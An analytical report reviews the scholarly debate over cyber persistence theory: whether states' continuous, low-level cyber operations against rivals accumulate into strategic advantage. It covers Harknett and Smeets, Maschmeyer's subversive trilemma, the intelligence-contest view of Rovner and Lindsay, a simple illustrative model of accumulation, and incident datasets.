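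The theorists partly answer this in their 2023 letter, where they argue that peacetime campaigns also help a state prepare for a crisis or war. Fischerkeller had already conceded that a cyber fait accompli might serve as a foothold for later coercion. This is sensible, since armies also spend most of peacetime preparing. But it weakens the claim that cyber campaigns are an alternative to war, because the same access can serve as a substitute for fighting and as preparation for it. The theorists also write in the letter that nobody knows whether cyber operations would calm or inflame a crisis between nuclear-armed states. The theory can therefore explain how China got its access and why the United States didn't go to war over it, but it is little help in predicting when China would use that access.

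Competing accounts explain the access at least as easily. In Chesney, Smeets and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable*, Joshua Rovner argues that cyber conflict is mostly an intelligence contest, and he lists placing assets before a possible war among the things intelligence services have always done. He mainly means assets for collecting information, but he also discusses foreign preparations for attacks on infrastructure. Healey and Snyder offer a political explanation, that Xi Jinping believes he needs to threaten American infrastructure credibly. Volt Typhoon is good evidence that states take what they can get below the threshold, but poor evidence that they do so instead of preparing for war.

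### Can a state leave the contest?

Lennart Maschmeyer, a researcher at ETH Zurich, disputes the first step of the argument. He argues that states choose how connected to be, rather than simply finding themselves in an interconnected world. They can disconnect a system for a few days during an attack, or permanently. On his account, a state connects because it expects to benefit, its rivals then choose whether to exploit the connection, and persistence matters only after both choices. Contact therefore depends on the particular states and targets, so it can't be the fixed condition that anarchy is for Waltz.

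He later used Stuxnet as an example of an attack that persistence alone could not have achieved. The computers that ran Iran's centrifuges weren't connected to the internet, so the attackers needed people on the ground to carry the worm into the plant.

Fischerkeller and Harknett's June 2020 paper contains an answer, although it doesn't mention Maschmeyer. They accept that constant contact "falls away" when states technically segment themselves, but they say this amounts to leaving the interconnected environment, so any state that stays in it is still in constant contact.

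This protects the theory from the counterexample by making the claim nearly true by definition, since connected states are the ones in contact. It also treats a state as either in cyberspace or out of it. A real state owns or depends on millions of machines, some exposed, some behind several layers of protection and a few with no connection at all. Iran was still in cyberspace when it kept its centrifuge controls offline, and it was in contact with its enemies in some places and not in others. Being offline did not keep those controls safe either. The theorists could count the breach as contact by other means, but then the contact would come from spies and careless contractors, which states had long before the internet.

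The evidence favors the theorists more than Stuxnet suggests, because isolated systems seem to be rare. Communications of the ACM quotes Sean McGurk, a former US cybersecurity official, as saying that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, his teams never found an industrial control network that was fully separate from the company's office network. They found an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and as many as 250 in extreme cases. Such companies are in nearly constant contact, whether or not they intended to be.

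The answer narrows the theory to the parts of a state that are connected and would be expensive to disconnect. That still covers a lot, including most of the theft that the theorists worry about, since banks, laboratories and political parties can hardly work without networks. The theory applies less clearly to the controls of power stations and water plants, because their owners could separate at least some of them from other networks, at some expense. For those systems, constant operations against foreign hackers are one option to weigh against disconnection, and the structure of cyberspace doesn't determine which is better.

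## How small operations are supposed to add up to strategic advantage

Cyber persistence theory gives states a reason to operate all the time, but a state can hack its rivals for years and end up no better off. Anyone who thinks that constant operations shift power must explain how small gains add up to a large one. The main attempt to do so is *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes*, in which Harknett and Smeets ask what states could achieve by linking their operations.

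### Operations and campaigns

Harknett and Smeets define a cyber operation as a series of coordinated actions against a computer or network to achieve a particular objective, such as copying files or shutting down a website. A campaign links several operations so that their effects add up. For example, a state that wants to catch up in missile defense might steal designs from several companies in different countries. Each theft might be of little use alone, but together they could save the state years of research or show it how to get past other countries' defenses.

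The definition of a campaign is broad. Separate hacking groups can work on the same campaign. It can last for years, with long gaps between operations, and its benefits may come much later. People's names and birthplaces rarely change, for instance, so a state that steals a large set of personal records can keep them until it finds a use for them. Campaigns also need different amounts of coordination. Many sources can spread false stories with little planning, but a state that steals industrial secrets needs an organization that can turn them into products. A campaign may therefore differ from a run of unrelated break-ins in little but the attacker's intent.

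*The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* (Smeets, 2018) describes two ways in which cyber operations can combine with conventional military ones, and both also apply within a campaign. In "pooled interdependence", each part contributes separately to a shared goal, as the attacks on Georgian websites and the Russian invasion did in 2008. In "sequential interdependence", one part makes the next possible. In 2007, for example, Israeli jets without stealth technology bombed a Syrian nuclear reactor while Syria's air defenses reportedly displayed a false picture of the sky. Sequential operations can achieve more than pooled ones, but one failed step may ruin everything that follows.

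Not every operation in a campaign has to be small. Harknett and Smeets note that a single operation might shake a whole society's faith in an institution, though its success may depend on earlier operations that prepared for it.

### What counts as an advantage

Harknett and Smeets use "strategic advantage" to mean a relative change in power, whether between two states, within a region or worldwide. The change can be economic, military or political, and it can involve beliefs as well as material things. They reject the common definition of power, getting others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, as too narrow. If two states start as equals and one loses much of its ability to invent and produce things, the other has gained an advantage without making anyone do anything.

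A campaign can increase the attacker's power, reduce the victim's, or do both. Stolen designs, for example, might help the attacker build an industry. A campaign can also undermine the victim's trust, which is the focus of Harknett and Monica Kello's chapter in *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (2026), a collection by MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues from the London institute RUSI. Their example is the British National Crime Agency's operation against LockBit, a criminal group that locked victims' files for ransom. They argue that the agency disrupted the group's systems, complicated its routines and publicized the results, which gave its members reason to distrust first their equipment and then each other. The operation is a good example of effects reinforcing one another, but a criminal gang is probably easier to unsettle than a government.

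Scholars disagree about how large a change must be to count as strategic. Gartzke doubted that cyberwar would be the "final arbiter" of competition between states. Smeets replied that almost no capability would meet that standard, since armies, navies and air forces seldom decide a war alone either. That is fair, but Harknett and Smeets's own definition is too loose because it sets no minimum. Even a stolen memo that saves a trade negotiator an afternoon's work would count, since it shifts relative power by a tiny amount. The claim that small operations add up to strategic advantage is interesting only if campaigns change something governments care about, such as which country builds the better aircraft.

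### The "slow-bleed" and the "quick-stab"

Harknett and Smeets call a mix of smaller operations a "slow-bleed" strategy and contrast it with a "quick-stab", a single large attack. A government that would respond quickly to a blackout may never connect a hundred thefts from different organizations over ten years. Victims also tend to discover an operation long after it happened, which gives the attacker time to use what it took. Attackers can also exploit gaps in domestic law if one agency protects government networks, another investigates crimes and private companies look after themselves.

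A footnote in the article suggests that American military strength may itself push rivals toward such campaigns, because it deters them from armed attack. If so, the campaigns may only be the best option rivals have left, and their use doesn't show that they yield much strategic advantage.

Slow campaigns also give the victim time to recover. Martin Libicki of RAND, whom Harknett and Smeets quote, argued that attacks reveal vulnerabilities, which people then repair or work around, so that a society becomes harder to hurt. Libicki was writing about coercion, but the same repairs would limit a campaign that tries to drain an opponent's power. In *The Value of 1,000 Papercuts*, Etienne (2025), a US Army officer, likens a nuclear attack to a gunshot and a cyberattack to a paper cut, and suggests that a thousand cuts could coerce an opponent, although the theory under discussion is about gains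 that need no coercion. Paper cuts also heal, so a thousand of them spread over decades would do far less harm than a thousand in an hour.

Harknett and Smeets mostly suggest that small operations could gradually add up to strategic advantage. They write that campaigns "could potentially become a salient means" of gaining it, and introduce the idea with the question "what if". Their main evidence is what they call a "heuristic case study" of Chinese hacking, which illustrates a new way of looking at the facts but doesn't test it. They show, for example, that thefts of personal data from a government office, a health insurer, an airline and a hotel chain look more important if one state combined the data. They don't measure how much the hacking shifted the balance of power, and it's unclear whether anyone could.

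In places they go further and say the record supports the view that campaigns can be "pivotal in world affairs". The record clearly supports only the claim that states run campaigns. In a 2024 literature review, FFI, Norway's defense research institute, says more cautiously that effects on an opponent's important digital systems "may change the balance of power".

### Scale and covert action

Covert action means influencing events abroad while hiding who is responsible. Warner (2019), in *A Matter of Trust*, argued that it has always been marginal to war and diplomacy because it had to stay small to stay secret. During the Second World War, a few officers could secretly negotiate the surrender of German forces in northern Italy, but they couldn't carry it out without involving hundreds or thousands of others. An operation that grew too large to hide either failed or became part of something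 public.

Michael Warner, a historian at the US Department of Defense, thinks cyberspace "seems to have fixed covert action's problem of scale". Operators can now reach millions of people cheaply without revealing who they are, as Russia's Internet Research Agency did on American social media before the 2016 election. Victims sometimes work out who was responsible, but Warner points out that attribution is not proof, and a government isn't responding while it spends months arguing about standards of proof.

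Harknett and Smeets take Warner to mean that marginal effects can now add up until covert action becomes an independent factor in international relations. But in his article, Warner describes covert action as "not an independent factor" and says only that the rule that keeps it marginal "may now be changing".

The stronger reading also fails to distinguish reach from accumulation. Reach is how many people or computers an operation affects, and cyberspace has plainly increased it. Accumulation depends on whether the effects last until the next ones arrive. An operation that disrupts a million computers adds nothing to the next one if they have all fully recovered by then.

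Fischerkeller and Harknett's version of the scale argument depends less on hiding who is responsible. They accept that a single operation may bring only a marginal gain, but argue that a state can repeat it across hundreds or thousands of poorly defended targets, such as companies with valuable designs. Together, these operations "could generate cumulative gains of potential strategic significance". The words "could" and "potential" matter because the total depends on how much of each gain survives.

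### A simple model of accumulation

The model below is this report's own illustration, and none of these theorists uses it. It treats a state's advantage as a stock, A, that changes every month:

A(next) = (1 − d + r)A + g

Each month the state makes a new gain of g. It loses a share d of its existing stock to repair and obsolescence, and gains a share r by reinvestment, which means using what it already has to get more. The numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary.

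Suppose a man steals one crate of apples a month from an orchard, and 5 percent of the apples in his cellar rot every month. Then g is 1, d is 5 percent and r is zero. His pile grows quickly at first but levels off at 20 crates, where one crate rots each month for the one he steals. He has to keep stealing just to stay at 20. If he stopped, half the pile would rot in about 14 months.

If d is larger than r, the stock levels off at g/(d − r), where monthly losses equal monthly gains. If the thief sells some of his apples to buy a better ladder, and this adds 3 percent of the pile each month, the ceiling rises from 20 crates to 50. If reinvestment adds more than 5 percent, there is no ceiling, because it adds apples faster than they rot. A hacker reinvests by using a stolen password to enter another network, or stolen money to hire more hackers.

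The table shows the advantage over time, starting from nothing, with g at 1 and d at 5 percent.

| Reinvestment (r) | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.2 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 35.1 | 45.6 | 50 |
| 6% | 12.7 | 81.7 | 230.0 | None |

After one year the three campaigns look much the same, but after ten years the best has more than eleven times the advantage of the worst. A good first year of break-ins is therefore weak evidence that an advantage will keep growing. Skeptics who expect campaigns to level off and critics who expect them to transform the balance of power could agree about every break-in so far and disagree only about d and r.

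In real campaigns, stolen designs and public distrust don't add up to a single number, and no state could compound its gains forever, if only because its rivals would run out of secrets worth stealing. The rates of gain and loss also affect each other. Cardon and Harry (2026) point out in *The Missing Grammar of Cyber Operations* that a disruptive cyber operation often uses up the access that made it possible, because the victim notices, resets its passwords and fixes the flaw. If an attacker doubles its monthly gain from 1 to 2, but the extra activity alerts defenders and doubles the monthly loss from 5 to 10 percent, the ceiling stays at 20.

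Edward Cardon, a retired general who once led Army Cyber Command, and Charles Harry, a former National Security Agency official, conclude that the effects of cyber operations in recent conflicts have rarely accumulated into a sustained advantage. "Activity can accumulate without compounding outcomes," they write. They think commanders could do better by deciding more carefully when to use their access to a target and when to save it. They write mainly about military operations that disrupt something. The problem is less severe for spies, who can often copy files without losing access.

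### What accumulation requires

The first requirement is capture: the attacker must gain something that matters or deprive the victim of it. Many successful intrusions don't meet this condition. Cardon and Harry give the example of a flood of traffic that takes down a public website nobody depends on, which succeeds as an attack but adds nothing to g.

Gains must also last, and how long they last depends greatly on what the attacker took. Secret access to a network, like Volt Typhoon's, can end once the victim discovers it, and Smeets describes offensive cyber capabilities as transitory, so a state must keep working to maintain them. Stolen information lasts longer, and some of it, such as a person's fingerprints, stays useful for life. If g is 1 and nothing is reinvested, an attacker who loses half its stock every month can never have more than 2, while one who loses 1 percent can reach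 100. A state that steals lasting information may therefore gain more than one that carries out more operations but collects access to networks.

Conversion means putting what was acquired to use. Stolen money needs little conversion, which makes North Korea's thefts from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges a convenient example for Fischerkeller and Harknett. Using stolen designs takes engineers, factories and time, and skeptics doubt that China has always been able to use what it took. If an attacker can use only a tenth of what it steals, g falls to 0.1 and the ceiling falls from 20 to 2.

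Harknett and Smeets make the good point in reply that a theft may harm the victim even if the thief never manages to use the stolen data. After hackers stole data about the F-35 fighter, Lockheed Martin had to rewrite software and redesign some of the plane's antennas and communications equipment. A state can thus weaken a rival with less need to turn stolen data into something useful than if it were trying to build its own power, though a company that has redesigned a vulnerable system may also end up with a better one.

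Finally, rivals must not match the gains. A review of *Cyber Persistence Theory* in War on the Rocks describes states as trying to gain more power and wealth than their competitors or, especially in Russia's case, to take more from competitors than they lose themselves. Suppose one state gains 1 a month and its rival gains 0.9, both with d at 5 percent and no reinvestment. Their advantages level off at 20 and 18, a lead of only 2. An analyst who counted only the first state's thefts would see it gain 12 every year and might badly overestimate its lead. Reinvestment would magnify the small difference in monthly gains. With r at 6 percent for both states, the lead would be 23 after ten years and still growing.

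The first state could also widen its lead by limiting its rival's gains. If it cut the rival's monthly gain from 0.9 to 0.5, again without reinvestment, the lead would eventually grow from 2 to 10. In The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, the cyber persistence theorists likewise count "inhibiting an adversary's gains" as a route to strategic success. In the model, better defenses would lower the rival's gains just as operations inside its networks would.

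## The skeptics' reply: spying and subversion on a larger scale

Harknett and Smeets answered the early skeptics by pointing out that a state can gain power without coercing anyone. A second round of skeptics, again including Gartzke and Lindsay, replied that spies have always tried to gain power this way, mostly with modest results. They accept that states hack each other constantly and that some of this hacking is useful, but they doubt that using computers to do more of what spies already do will shift much power between states.

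Both sides contributed to a 2020 roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, which asked six scholars whether cyber conflict is an "intelligence contest". Chesney and colleagues report in their editors' introduction that the six split almost evenly between yes and no.

### A contest that nobody wins

Rovner, who argued that cyber conflict is an intelligence contest, calls such a contest "an information duel". Each side tries to know more than the other and to keep information from the other. Rival services collect secrets and use them for practical gain, for instance by copying weapons. They also undermine each other's morale, institutions and alliances, sabotage each other's intelligence work, and place assets that would be useful in a war. Rovner thinks computers have changed the extent of these activities but not their nature.

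If he is right, success will be hard to recognize. In a war, an army can measure its progress by the ground it has taken, and the war has to end, usually with both sides agreeing on who is stronger. A spy service can count the networks it has entered, but that number matters only if the information helps a leader decide something. One prime minister may change her negotiating position after reading a stolen cable, while her successor ignores the next one. An intelligence contest also has no natural end, so even a major success is seldom final.

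Gartzke and Lindsay gave a reason to expect the gains to stay small: hackers depend on deception, which gets harder as the target gets more valuable. Valuable targets tend to be complex, so intruders are more likely to leave clues, and the owners are more likely to investigate. Deceiving many well-defended targets at once is also hard, because each needs its own trick. Fischerkeller and Harknett set out this argument before disputing it.

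*Age of Deception* (Lindsay 2025) is the current version of this view, and calls such activity "secret statecraft". It starts from the paradox that cooperation makes conflict possible. For example, a hacker's email attachment works because nearly all attachments are harmless, so people open them. Lindsay agrees that digital systems have greatly expanded the scope and scale of espionage and subversion. But he thinks success depends less on sophisticated technology than on political context, since spies and hackers both need a vulnerable institution and a clandestine organization that can exploit it. Complex systems also give attackers more ways to fool themselves, and defenders more ways to fool attackers. A company could, for instance, leave faulty blueprints where an intruder is sure to find them.

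Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict at Columbia University, found the theory convincing for elite operations. In *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, Healey (2026) particularly praises the book's account of Stuxnet. In that account, the worm gave Washington an option between war and doing nothing, which helped dissuade Israel from starting a preventive war and encouraged Iran to negotiate. Lindsay is a skeptic, but he credits the worm with a large effect, which shows that he doesn't regard secret statecraft as trivial.

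Healey's main complaint is that the book studies a few masterful operations and ignores the quantity of simpler ones. The computer worms of the late 1990s and early 2000s spread fast because nearly all computers had the same flaws, so the worms' makers needed to know very little about any particular victim. Ransomware gangs extorted $602 million from more than 1,800 victims in 2021 by going after whoever would pay. These examples are a good answer to the claim that every target needs its own deception, but only for ordinary targets, and Healey agrees with Lindsay about well-defended ones.

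Healey also doubts that technology helps defenders as much as attackers, but his figures only partly support that doubt. In 2011 victims took an average of 416 days to discover a breach, but by 2025 they discovered about 62 percent of incidents within 30 days, which makes it harder for an intruder to stay for years. But the fastest quarter of attackers in 2025, using AI and other automation, stole data within 72 minutes. The time between the first report of a software flaw and its first exploitation also fell, from 2.3 years in 2018 to 2.6 days in 2026, while organizations still took 243 days on average to install a fix. Lindsay's balance between attackers and defenders therefore looks more plausible for long-term access than for quick theft.

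### Maschmeyer's trilemma

"Intelligence" covers everything from reading someone's mail to fighting a secret war, so the label alone doesn't explain what hackers can achieve. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) offers a more specific theory. It classes hacking as subversion, which means secretly exploiting weaknesses in a system to make it harm its owner. Spies have long used subversion against organizations, and hackers apply the same method to computers.

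Subversion takes few resources because the attacker uses the victim's own equipment. But the attacker has to find a weakness in a system somebody else designed, exploit it without being noticed, gain control, and keep it until the damage is done. A victim who notices before then can arrest the spy or delete the code. Military force doesn't have this problem, because a bomb is just as destructive when the target sees it coming.

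Maschmeyer argues that these difficulties limit three things:

- **Speed** is the time from starting an operation to producing an effect.
- **Intensity** combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are.
- **Control** is the attacker's hold over the system and over what happens once the system misbehaves.

Improving any one of them tends to worsen the other two. Suppose a man takes a job as a night cleaner to sabotage a rival's bakery. If he acts on his first night, he doesn't know how the equipment works, and he may achieve nothing or burn the place down. If he wants to ruin the bread in all ten branches, he needs more keys and more accomplices, any of whom might be caught. If he wants to spoil one wedding cake and nothing else, he may have to work there for months first.

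Stuxnet took about five years to develop, and it still spread by accident far beyond the Iranian plant it targeted, until an antivirus company in Belarus found it. The Morris Worm of 1988 was even less controlled. Its author meant it as a harmless tool for mapping the early internet, but it copied itself so fast that it caused massive disruption.

Maschmeyer concludes that most operations are too slow, too weak or too unreliable to contribute much to a state's goals. The exceptions are what he calls "unicorn" scenarios, in which hackers are exceptionally skilled and lucky. He tested four hypotheses on five Russian operations against Ukraine. The cases supported three of them, but he could not test the fourth, that speeding up an operation reduces intensity and control.

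In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), Healey objected that some attacks reach many targets at once. Maschmeyer replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that a large-scale attack is not necessarily very useful. Healey had once suggested that Russia might shut down the internet, and Maschmeyer asked what Russia would gain from that besides mayhem.

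In the most important passage of that reply, Maschmeyer concedes that espionage is "beyond the scope of the trilemma theory", which covers operations that manipulate, disrupt or damage something. Copying files doesn't require intensity in his sense, because nothing has to be damaged. Theft is the persistence theorists' favorite example, so his argument doesn't address much of their case.

Maschmeyer adds that spies still need a vulnerability and have to avoid discovery. He cites a group of hackers, probably linked to the Chinese government, who broke into Microsoft's Exchange email servers. They began on a small scale but went after many more victims once a security firm detected them, and Microsoft soon released a fix. Maschmeyer sees this as evidence that scale leads to discovery. It is also evidence that discovery doesn't stop hackers from stealing what they can before they lose access.

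Maschmeyer also names two situations in which cyber operations might be worthwhile. One is a long, low-stakes rivalry between unequal states, although he thinks success there could take decades. The other is a high-stakes rivalry between nuclear powers that expect to fight eventually, such as the United States and China. Even then he expects marginal changes, which would matter only if the two were closely matched and neither was growing exponentially. Persistence theorists care most about the US-Chinese rivalry, so he disagrees with them less here than his general conclusion suggests.

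### Manipulation, erosion and overthrow

Maschmeyer later compared what spies and hackers can each achieve through three strategies of subversion. Manipulation means secretly steering another government's policy. Erosion means slowly weakening an adversary's economy, institutions and public trust. Overthrow means replacing an adversary's government.

Hackers are poorly placed to manipulate leaders directly. In the 1970s an East German spy, Günter Guillaume, became one of the closest advisers of the West German chancellor, Willy Brandt. A hacker who reads a chancellor's messages can't gain that kind of trust. Cyber manipulation therefore has to work mainly through public opinion, which requires reaching a very large audience and changing minds. It is also less useful against governments that can ignore their public.

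Overthrowing a government by hacking is harder still. In Iran in 1953 the CIA relied on a network of local agents to stir up a revolt, and in Guatemala in 1954 it trained a rebel force. Hackers could help such a movement communicate or spread its message, but somebody still has to train the fighters and deliver the supplies.

The remaining possibility is erosion. Hackers have caused blackouts, disrupted economies and temporarily paralyzed institutions, which might wear an opponent down. Slowness matters less in a campaign that would take years anyway. Maschmeyer credits the persistence theorists with recognizing that cyber campaigns are erosive, but he disagrees with them about whether erosion works.

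Maschmeyer thinks erosion by hacking takes great resources. An attacker has to get into systems across a whole country and stay hidden in them, which requires many highly skilled people. The Soviet Union had a similar problem with its "illegals", spies who lived abroad for years under false identities before they were of any use. He therefore expects that only the largest and most advanced states can attempt it, contrary to the common belief that hacking favors the weak.

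He also expects it to fail in most cases, because technical success often brings little strategic gain. In his judgment, Stuxnet broke centrifuges without significantly slowing Iran's progress, and probably cost more than the damage it did. Lindsay rates it higher because he counts the diplomacy as well as the centrifuges. Much of the disruption hackers cause is temporary, whereas an agent inside a ministry can cause confusion and delay for years. In 1944 the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's predecessor, wrote a handbook on how to do this. Hackers can't easily do the same while people still make most of an organization's decisions, but that obstacle will shrink if organizations hand more of those decisions to software.

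The prediction of failure is less secure than the rest. Maschmeyer finds no evidence that subversion measurably affected any rivalry between great powers, in the Cold War or since. But he also says that success is hard to define for a strategy that aims for slight change over a long time. A failed coup is obvious, but erosion with no measured effect may have failed or may have worked too slowly for anyone to isolate its effect. His argument is strongest against the idea that sabotage can bring down or cripple a rival.

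### The persistence theorists' answer

Gartzke wrote that to matter in grand strategy, cyber operations would have to do what states normally use military force for: deter or compel an opponent, maintain or alter the balance of power, or resist or impose a disputed outcome. Fischerkeller and Harknett apply this standard. They concede that operations short of armed conflict don't deter or compel, but claim that such operations already do the other two.

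Their reply about deception is good. They think Lindsay ranks targets by how useful they would be for making threats. A state that wants to build better turbines may value a small, poorly defended manufacturer above a power grid, and could get what it wants without breaking into a well-defended target.

This shows that deception needn't keep campaigns small, but not how much the stolen goods are worth. Fischerkeller and Harknett say that growth in the scope and scale of operations has produced a difference in kind. They cite a decade of US threat assessments reporting more and bigger operations every year, but these are evidence of behavior, not effects. North Korea's use of stolen money to resist sanctions is better evidence because it at least connects the hacking to a disputed outcome.

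Despite their tone, both sides hold that most cyber activity isn't war, that states have good reasons to do more of it, and that it tends not to escalate. Fischerkeller and Harknett attribute the lack of escalation to agreed competition, while Gartzke and Lindsay think hackers avoid the most valuable targets for fear of exposure and retaliation. Gartzke and Lindsay also suggest that cyber operations could act as a safety valve in a crisis. Rovner is less sure, and notes that aggressive spying can also prolong a rivalry that both governments would like to end.

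Fischerkeller and Harknett proposed combining the theories, using the structure of cyberspace to explain why states persist and intelligence studies to explain how they deceive. The intelligence contest would then be part of their own "strategic competition", and they add that the reverse doesn't hold.

### Disagreements about words

Much of the roundtable is about what "intelligence" means. Warner thinks secrecy keeps intelligence work small, so anything very large or fairly open must be something else. His example is China's "Great Firewall", which censors the internet for nearly a billion people, and he writes that in cyberspace operations "quantity has assumed its own quality". Lindsay defines intelligence by its reliance on deception, so even a huge deception counts. He writes that scale "does not make intelligence new, but it makes it newly relevant".

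Warner and Lindsay could agree on every fact about a campaign and still classify it differently. Two campaigns can both count as spying or subversion and differ greatly in the damage they can do.

The word "strategic" causes a similar problem, because neither skeptic denies that states hack to gain on their rivals. Rovner includes using stolen technology to change the balance of capabilities in his list of what intelligence services do. According to Healey, Lindsay's book opens by defining secret statecraft as organized deception "for strategic advantage", a phrase Harknett and Smeets also use.

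The labels still have practical consequences. In 2018 Congress affirmed that clandestine military operations in cyberspace could count as traditional military activity, so the rules for covert action need not apply to them. Chesney and colleagues point out that if cyber conflict is a form of spying, there is less need to negotiate new norms, because spies already follow some. During the Cold War, for instance, American and Soviet services left each other's families alone.

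Lindsay also suspects that Cyber Command prefers military language because it helps a young organization win money and independence. He compares its doctrine to strategic bombing, which served the US Air Force well in its early years even though it often disappointed in practice. He may be right about the motive, but that would not show that the doctrine is wrong.

### Disagreements about facts

Even if everyone agreed to call all of this "hacking by governments", they would still disagree about whether doing it on a larger scale changes the kind of effect it has, whether states keep and use what they gain, and whether rivals' gains cancel out.

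The factual question about scale is whether many small operations can together do something that no single one could. Size alone is a poor sign of such an effect. Nina Kollars of the Naval War College told the roundtable about three American students who wrote malicious code to make money by sabotaging rival hosts of the video game Minecraft and drawing more paying traffic to themselves. After they shared the code, it powered an enormous attack, one of the most disruptive of 2016.

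Chesney and colleagues suspect that secrecy falls as scale rises, which may also limit what larger operations can achieve. They note that none of the contributors dealt with this problem properly. Its severity probably depends on the type of operation, since discovery hurts a saboteur more than a thief who has already copied the data.

The disagreement about keeping and using gains concerns retention and conversion, two of the conditions for accumulation described earlier. Rovner says China has tried to use stolen information to reduce its military disadvantages "with mixed results". Fischerkeller and Harknett treat the same thefts as gains that shift power. Evidence about engineers, factories and weapons could settle much of this dispute.

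A natural inference from the skeptics' view is that rivals' gains cancel, though nobody in the roundtable argues this outright. Rovner describes the contest as reciprocal, and Lindsay expects defenders to enjoy the same advantages as attackers. If two card players peek at each other's hands, neither gains much on the other, but both will beat a third player who doesn't peek. Similarly, two states could cancel each other's gains and still pull ahead of everyone else.

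Gains are also less likely to cancel out when rivals take different things. An American spy who learns what Chinese leaders said in a meeting doesn't undo China's theft of an aircraft design. North Korea's thefts of money may not be offset at all, because its victims can hardly recover their losses by stealing from North Korean banks.

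## Whether the claim of cumulative effects can be tested

The claim of cumulative effects can be tested only if some possible finding would count against it, and it isn't obvious that any would. Harknett and Smeets argue that a victim may never connect a hundred small thefts spread over ten years. Large losses would therefore seem to support the theory, but an analyst who found none couldn't rule out that the attackers had hidden them well. The theorists can also say that the effects haven't appeared yet, because a state may steal personal records now and find a use for them in 2040.

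Skeptics who study coercion have less trouble with secrecy. In *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, Valeriano and Maness (2018) say that a good theory should be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could show it to be wrong. They also ask whether an attack can coerce a state that doesn't know about it. It can't, so a study of coercion can ignore intrusions that nobody noticed. Those intrusions still matter to a study of exploitation, because theft often works best when nobody notices.

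The charge is serious, but it can be answered. If traces of theft would confirm the claim and their absence is attributed to secrecy, the claim has to be tested by the theft's effects. This is harder for data than for physical goods, because a copied file remains with its owner, so the test has to measure what the thief gained. But if years of theft have shifted power between two states, the shift must eventually appear in something observable, such as better aircraft, a larger market share or a government that can ignore sanctions. Secrecy hides the theft much better than it hides these results. The main difficulty is to show that the theft caused them.

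The claims about behavior, effect and prescription need different tests. A record of who hacked whom, and how often, provides much of the evidence needed to test the claim about behavior. Testing the claim about effect requires a comparison with what would have happened without the hacking, and testing the prescription requires comparing continuous operations with an alternative.

A test is also useful only if the two sides expect different results. Perkovich wrote in August 2022 that cyber persistence theory "does not flunk the Ukraine test thus far", since it had predicted that cyber warfare would be rare. But Gartzke had also expected cyberattacks to be an accessory to armies, so the war in Ukraine doesn't support one view over the other.

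### Testing the claim about behavior

In *Cyber Conflict as Statecraft* (2026), William Akoto of American University used data on state-linked incidents from 2000 to 2020 to test something close to cyber persistence theory's claim about continuous operation. States with low or middling capabilities were unlikely to hack persistently. The probability rose sharply among highly capable states, and those that had become persistent rarely returned to occasional hacking. Neither a country's openness to trade nor its leader's time in office reliably predicted the pattern.

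This partly supports the theory. If the structure of cyberspace drives persistence, differences in trade and leadership should matter little. But the theory describes a pressure on every connected state, and most states don't respond to it by hacking persistently. Fischerkeller and Harknett can answer that states may ignore the imperative and suffer for it, or that poor states can't afford to follow it.

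Akoto's own explanation has more to do with institutions. Starting a serious cyber unit is expensive, but once a government has one and has found it useful, operations become routine. Routine could keep a state hacking even if the gains were modest, so persistence alone doesn't show that the structure of cyberspace compels the state to continue. One could try to separate the explanations by checking whether capable states lose ground when they stop hacking, but hardly any of them stop.

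*A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) examines whole campaigns, using 1,509 technical reports from 2014 to 2023 on hacking groups that typically work for states. The researchers extracted most of the information with language models but checked by hand how long each attack lasted. Campaigns lasted from one day to nearly five years, and 137 days on average. A few groups, including North Korea's Lazarus and Russia's APT28 and APT29, carried out a large share of them. Activity often coincided with elections, wars and other crises. The researchers take this as a sign that hackers had scouted their targets and were waiting for a good moment.

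That is decent evidence of sustained and planned work. But a "campaign" in this study is roughly the activity described in one technical report. Harknett and Smeets mean something larger, which may involve several groups and pause for years, so the average of 137 days doesn't measure how long states pursue a strategic goal.

Akoto's *Unpacking state-sponsored cyber conflict* (2026) also tries to reconcile the two camps by treating cyber conflict as an intelligence contest in which states organize some campaigns to impose cumulative costs. It uses cases including Stuxnet, Russia's interference in the 2016 US election and Chinese espionage to explain why the cumulative impact varies. These are some of the most famous cyber campaigns, and campaigns tend to become famous because people think they had large effects. They can show how effects might accumulate, but they are a poor guide to how often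 that happens.

### What the incident data can show

Some of the best evidence against coercion comes from the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which Valeriano and Maness built with colleagues. It lists publicly reported cyber operations between pairs of rival states. Version 2.0, released in 2022, appears to be the latest and contains 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. An incident may include many separate attacks that belong to one operation.

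In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the researchers report that 61 percent of the incidents were espionage, 28 percent were simple disruptions, and 10.7 percent were more serious "degradation" attacks. They rated severity from one, for probing a network, to ten, for mass death. No incident scored above six, and few scored five or six.

Victims made concessions in only 2.8 percent of the incidents. The previous version had 266 incidents and a concession rate of 4.5 percent. Both rates work out to about 12 concessions, so the number hardly changed when the researchers added 167 incidents. A government can hide a concession, but a great many governments would have to have done so to overturn this result.

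The same figures provide very little evidence about cumulative effects. If a state stole one part of an engine design from each of twenty companies, the dataset might list twenty thefts, all of low severity and none followed by a concession, which would look like twenty failures. Those entries would stay the same even if the thief's engineers then built the engine. The researchers coded what the attacker did, how much harm each incident caused and whether the victim conceded, but a shift in power could come from what the attacker did with the results years later. *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) uses a longer name for the dataset that includes the word "campaign", but the percentages above are shares of incidents.

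The large share of espionage doesn't favor either side, because persistence theorists expect exploitation to be more common than coercion, and skeptics also expect a lot of spying.

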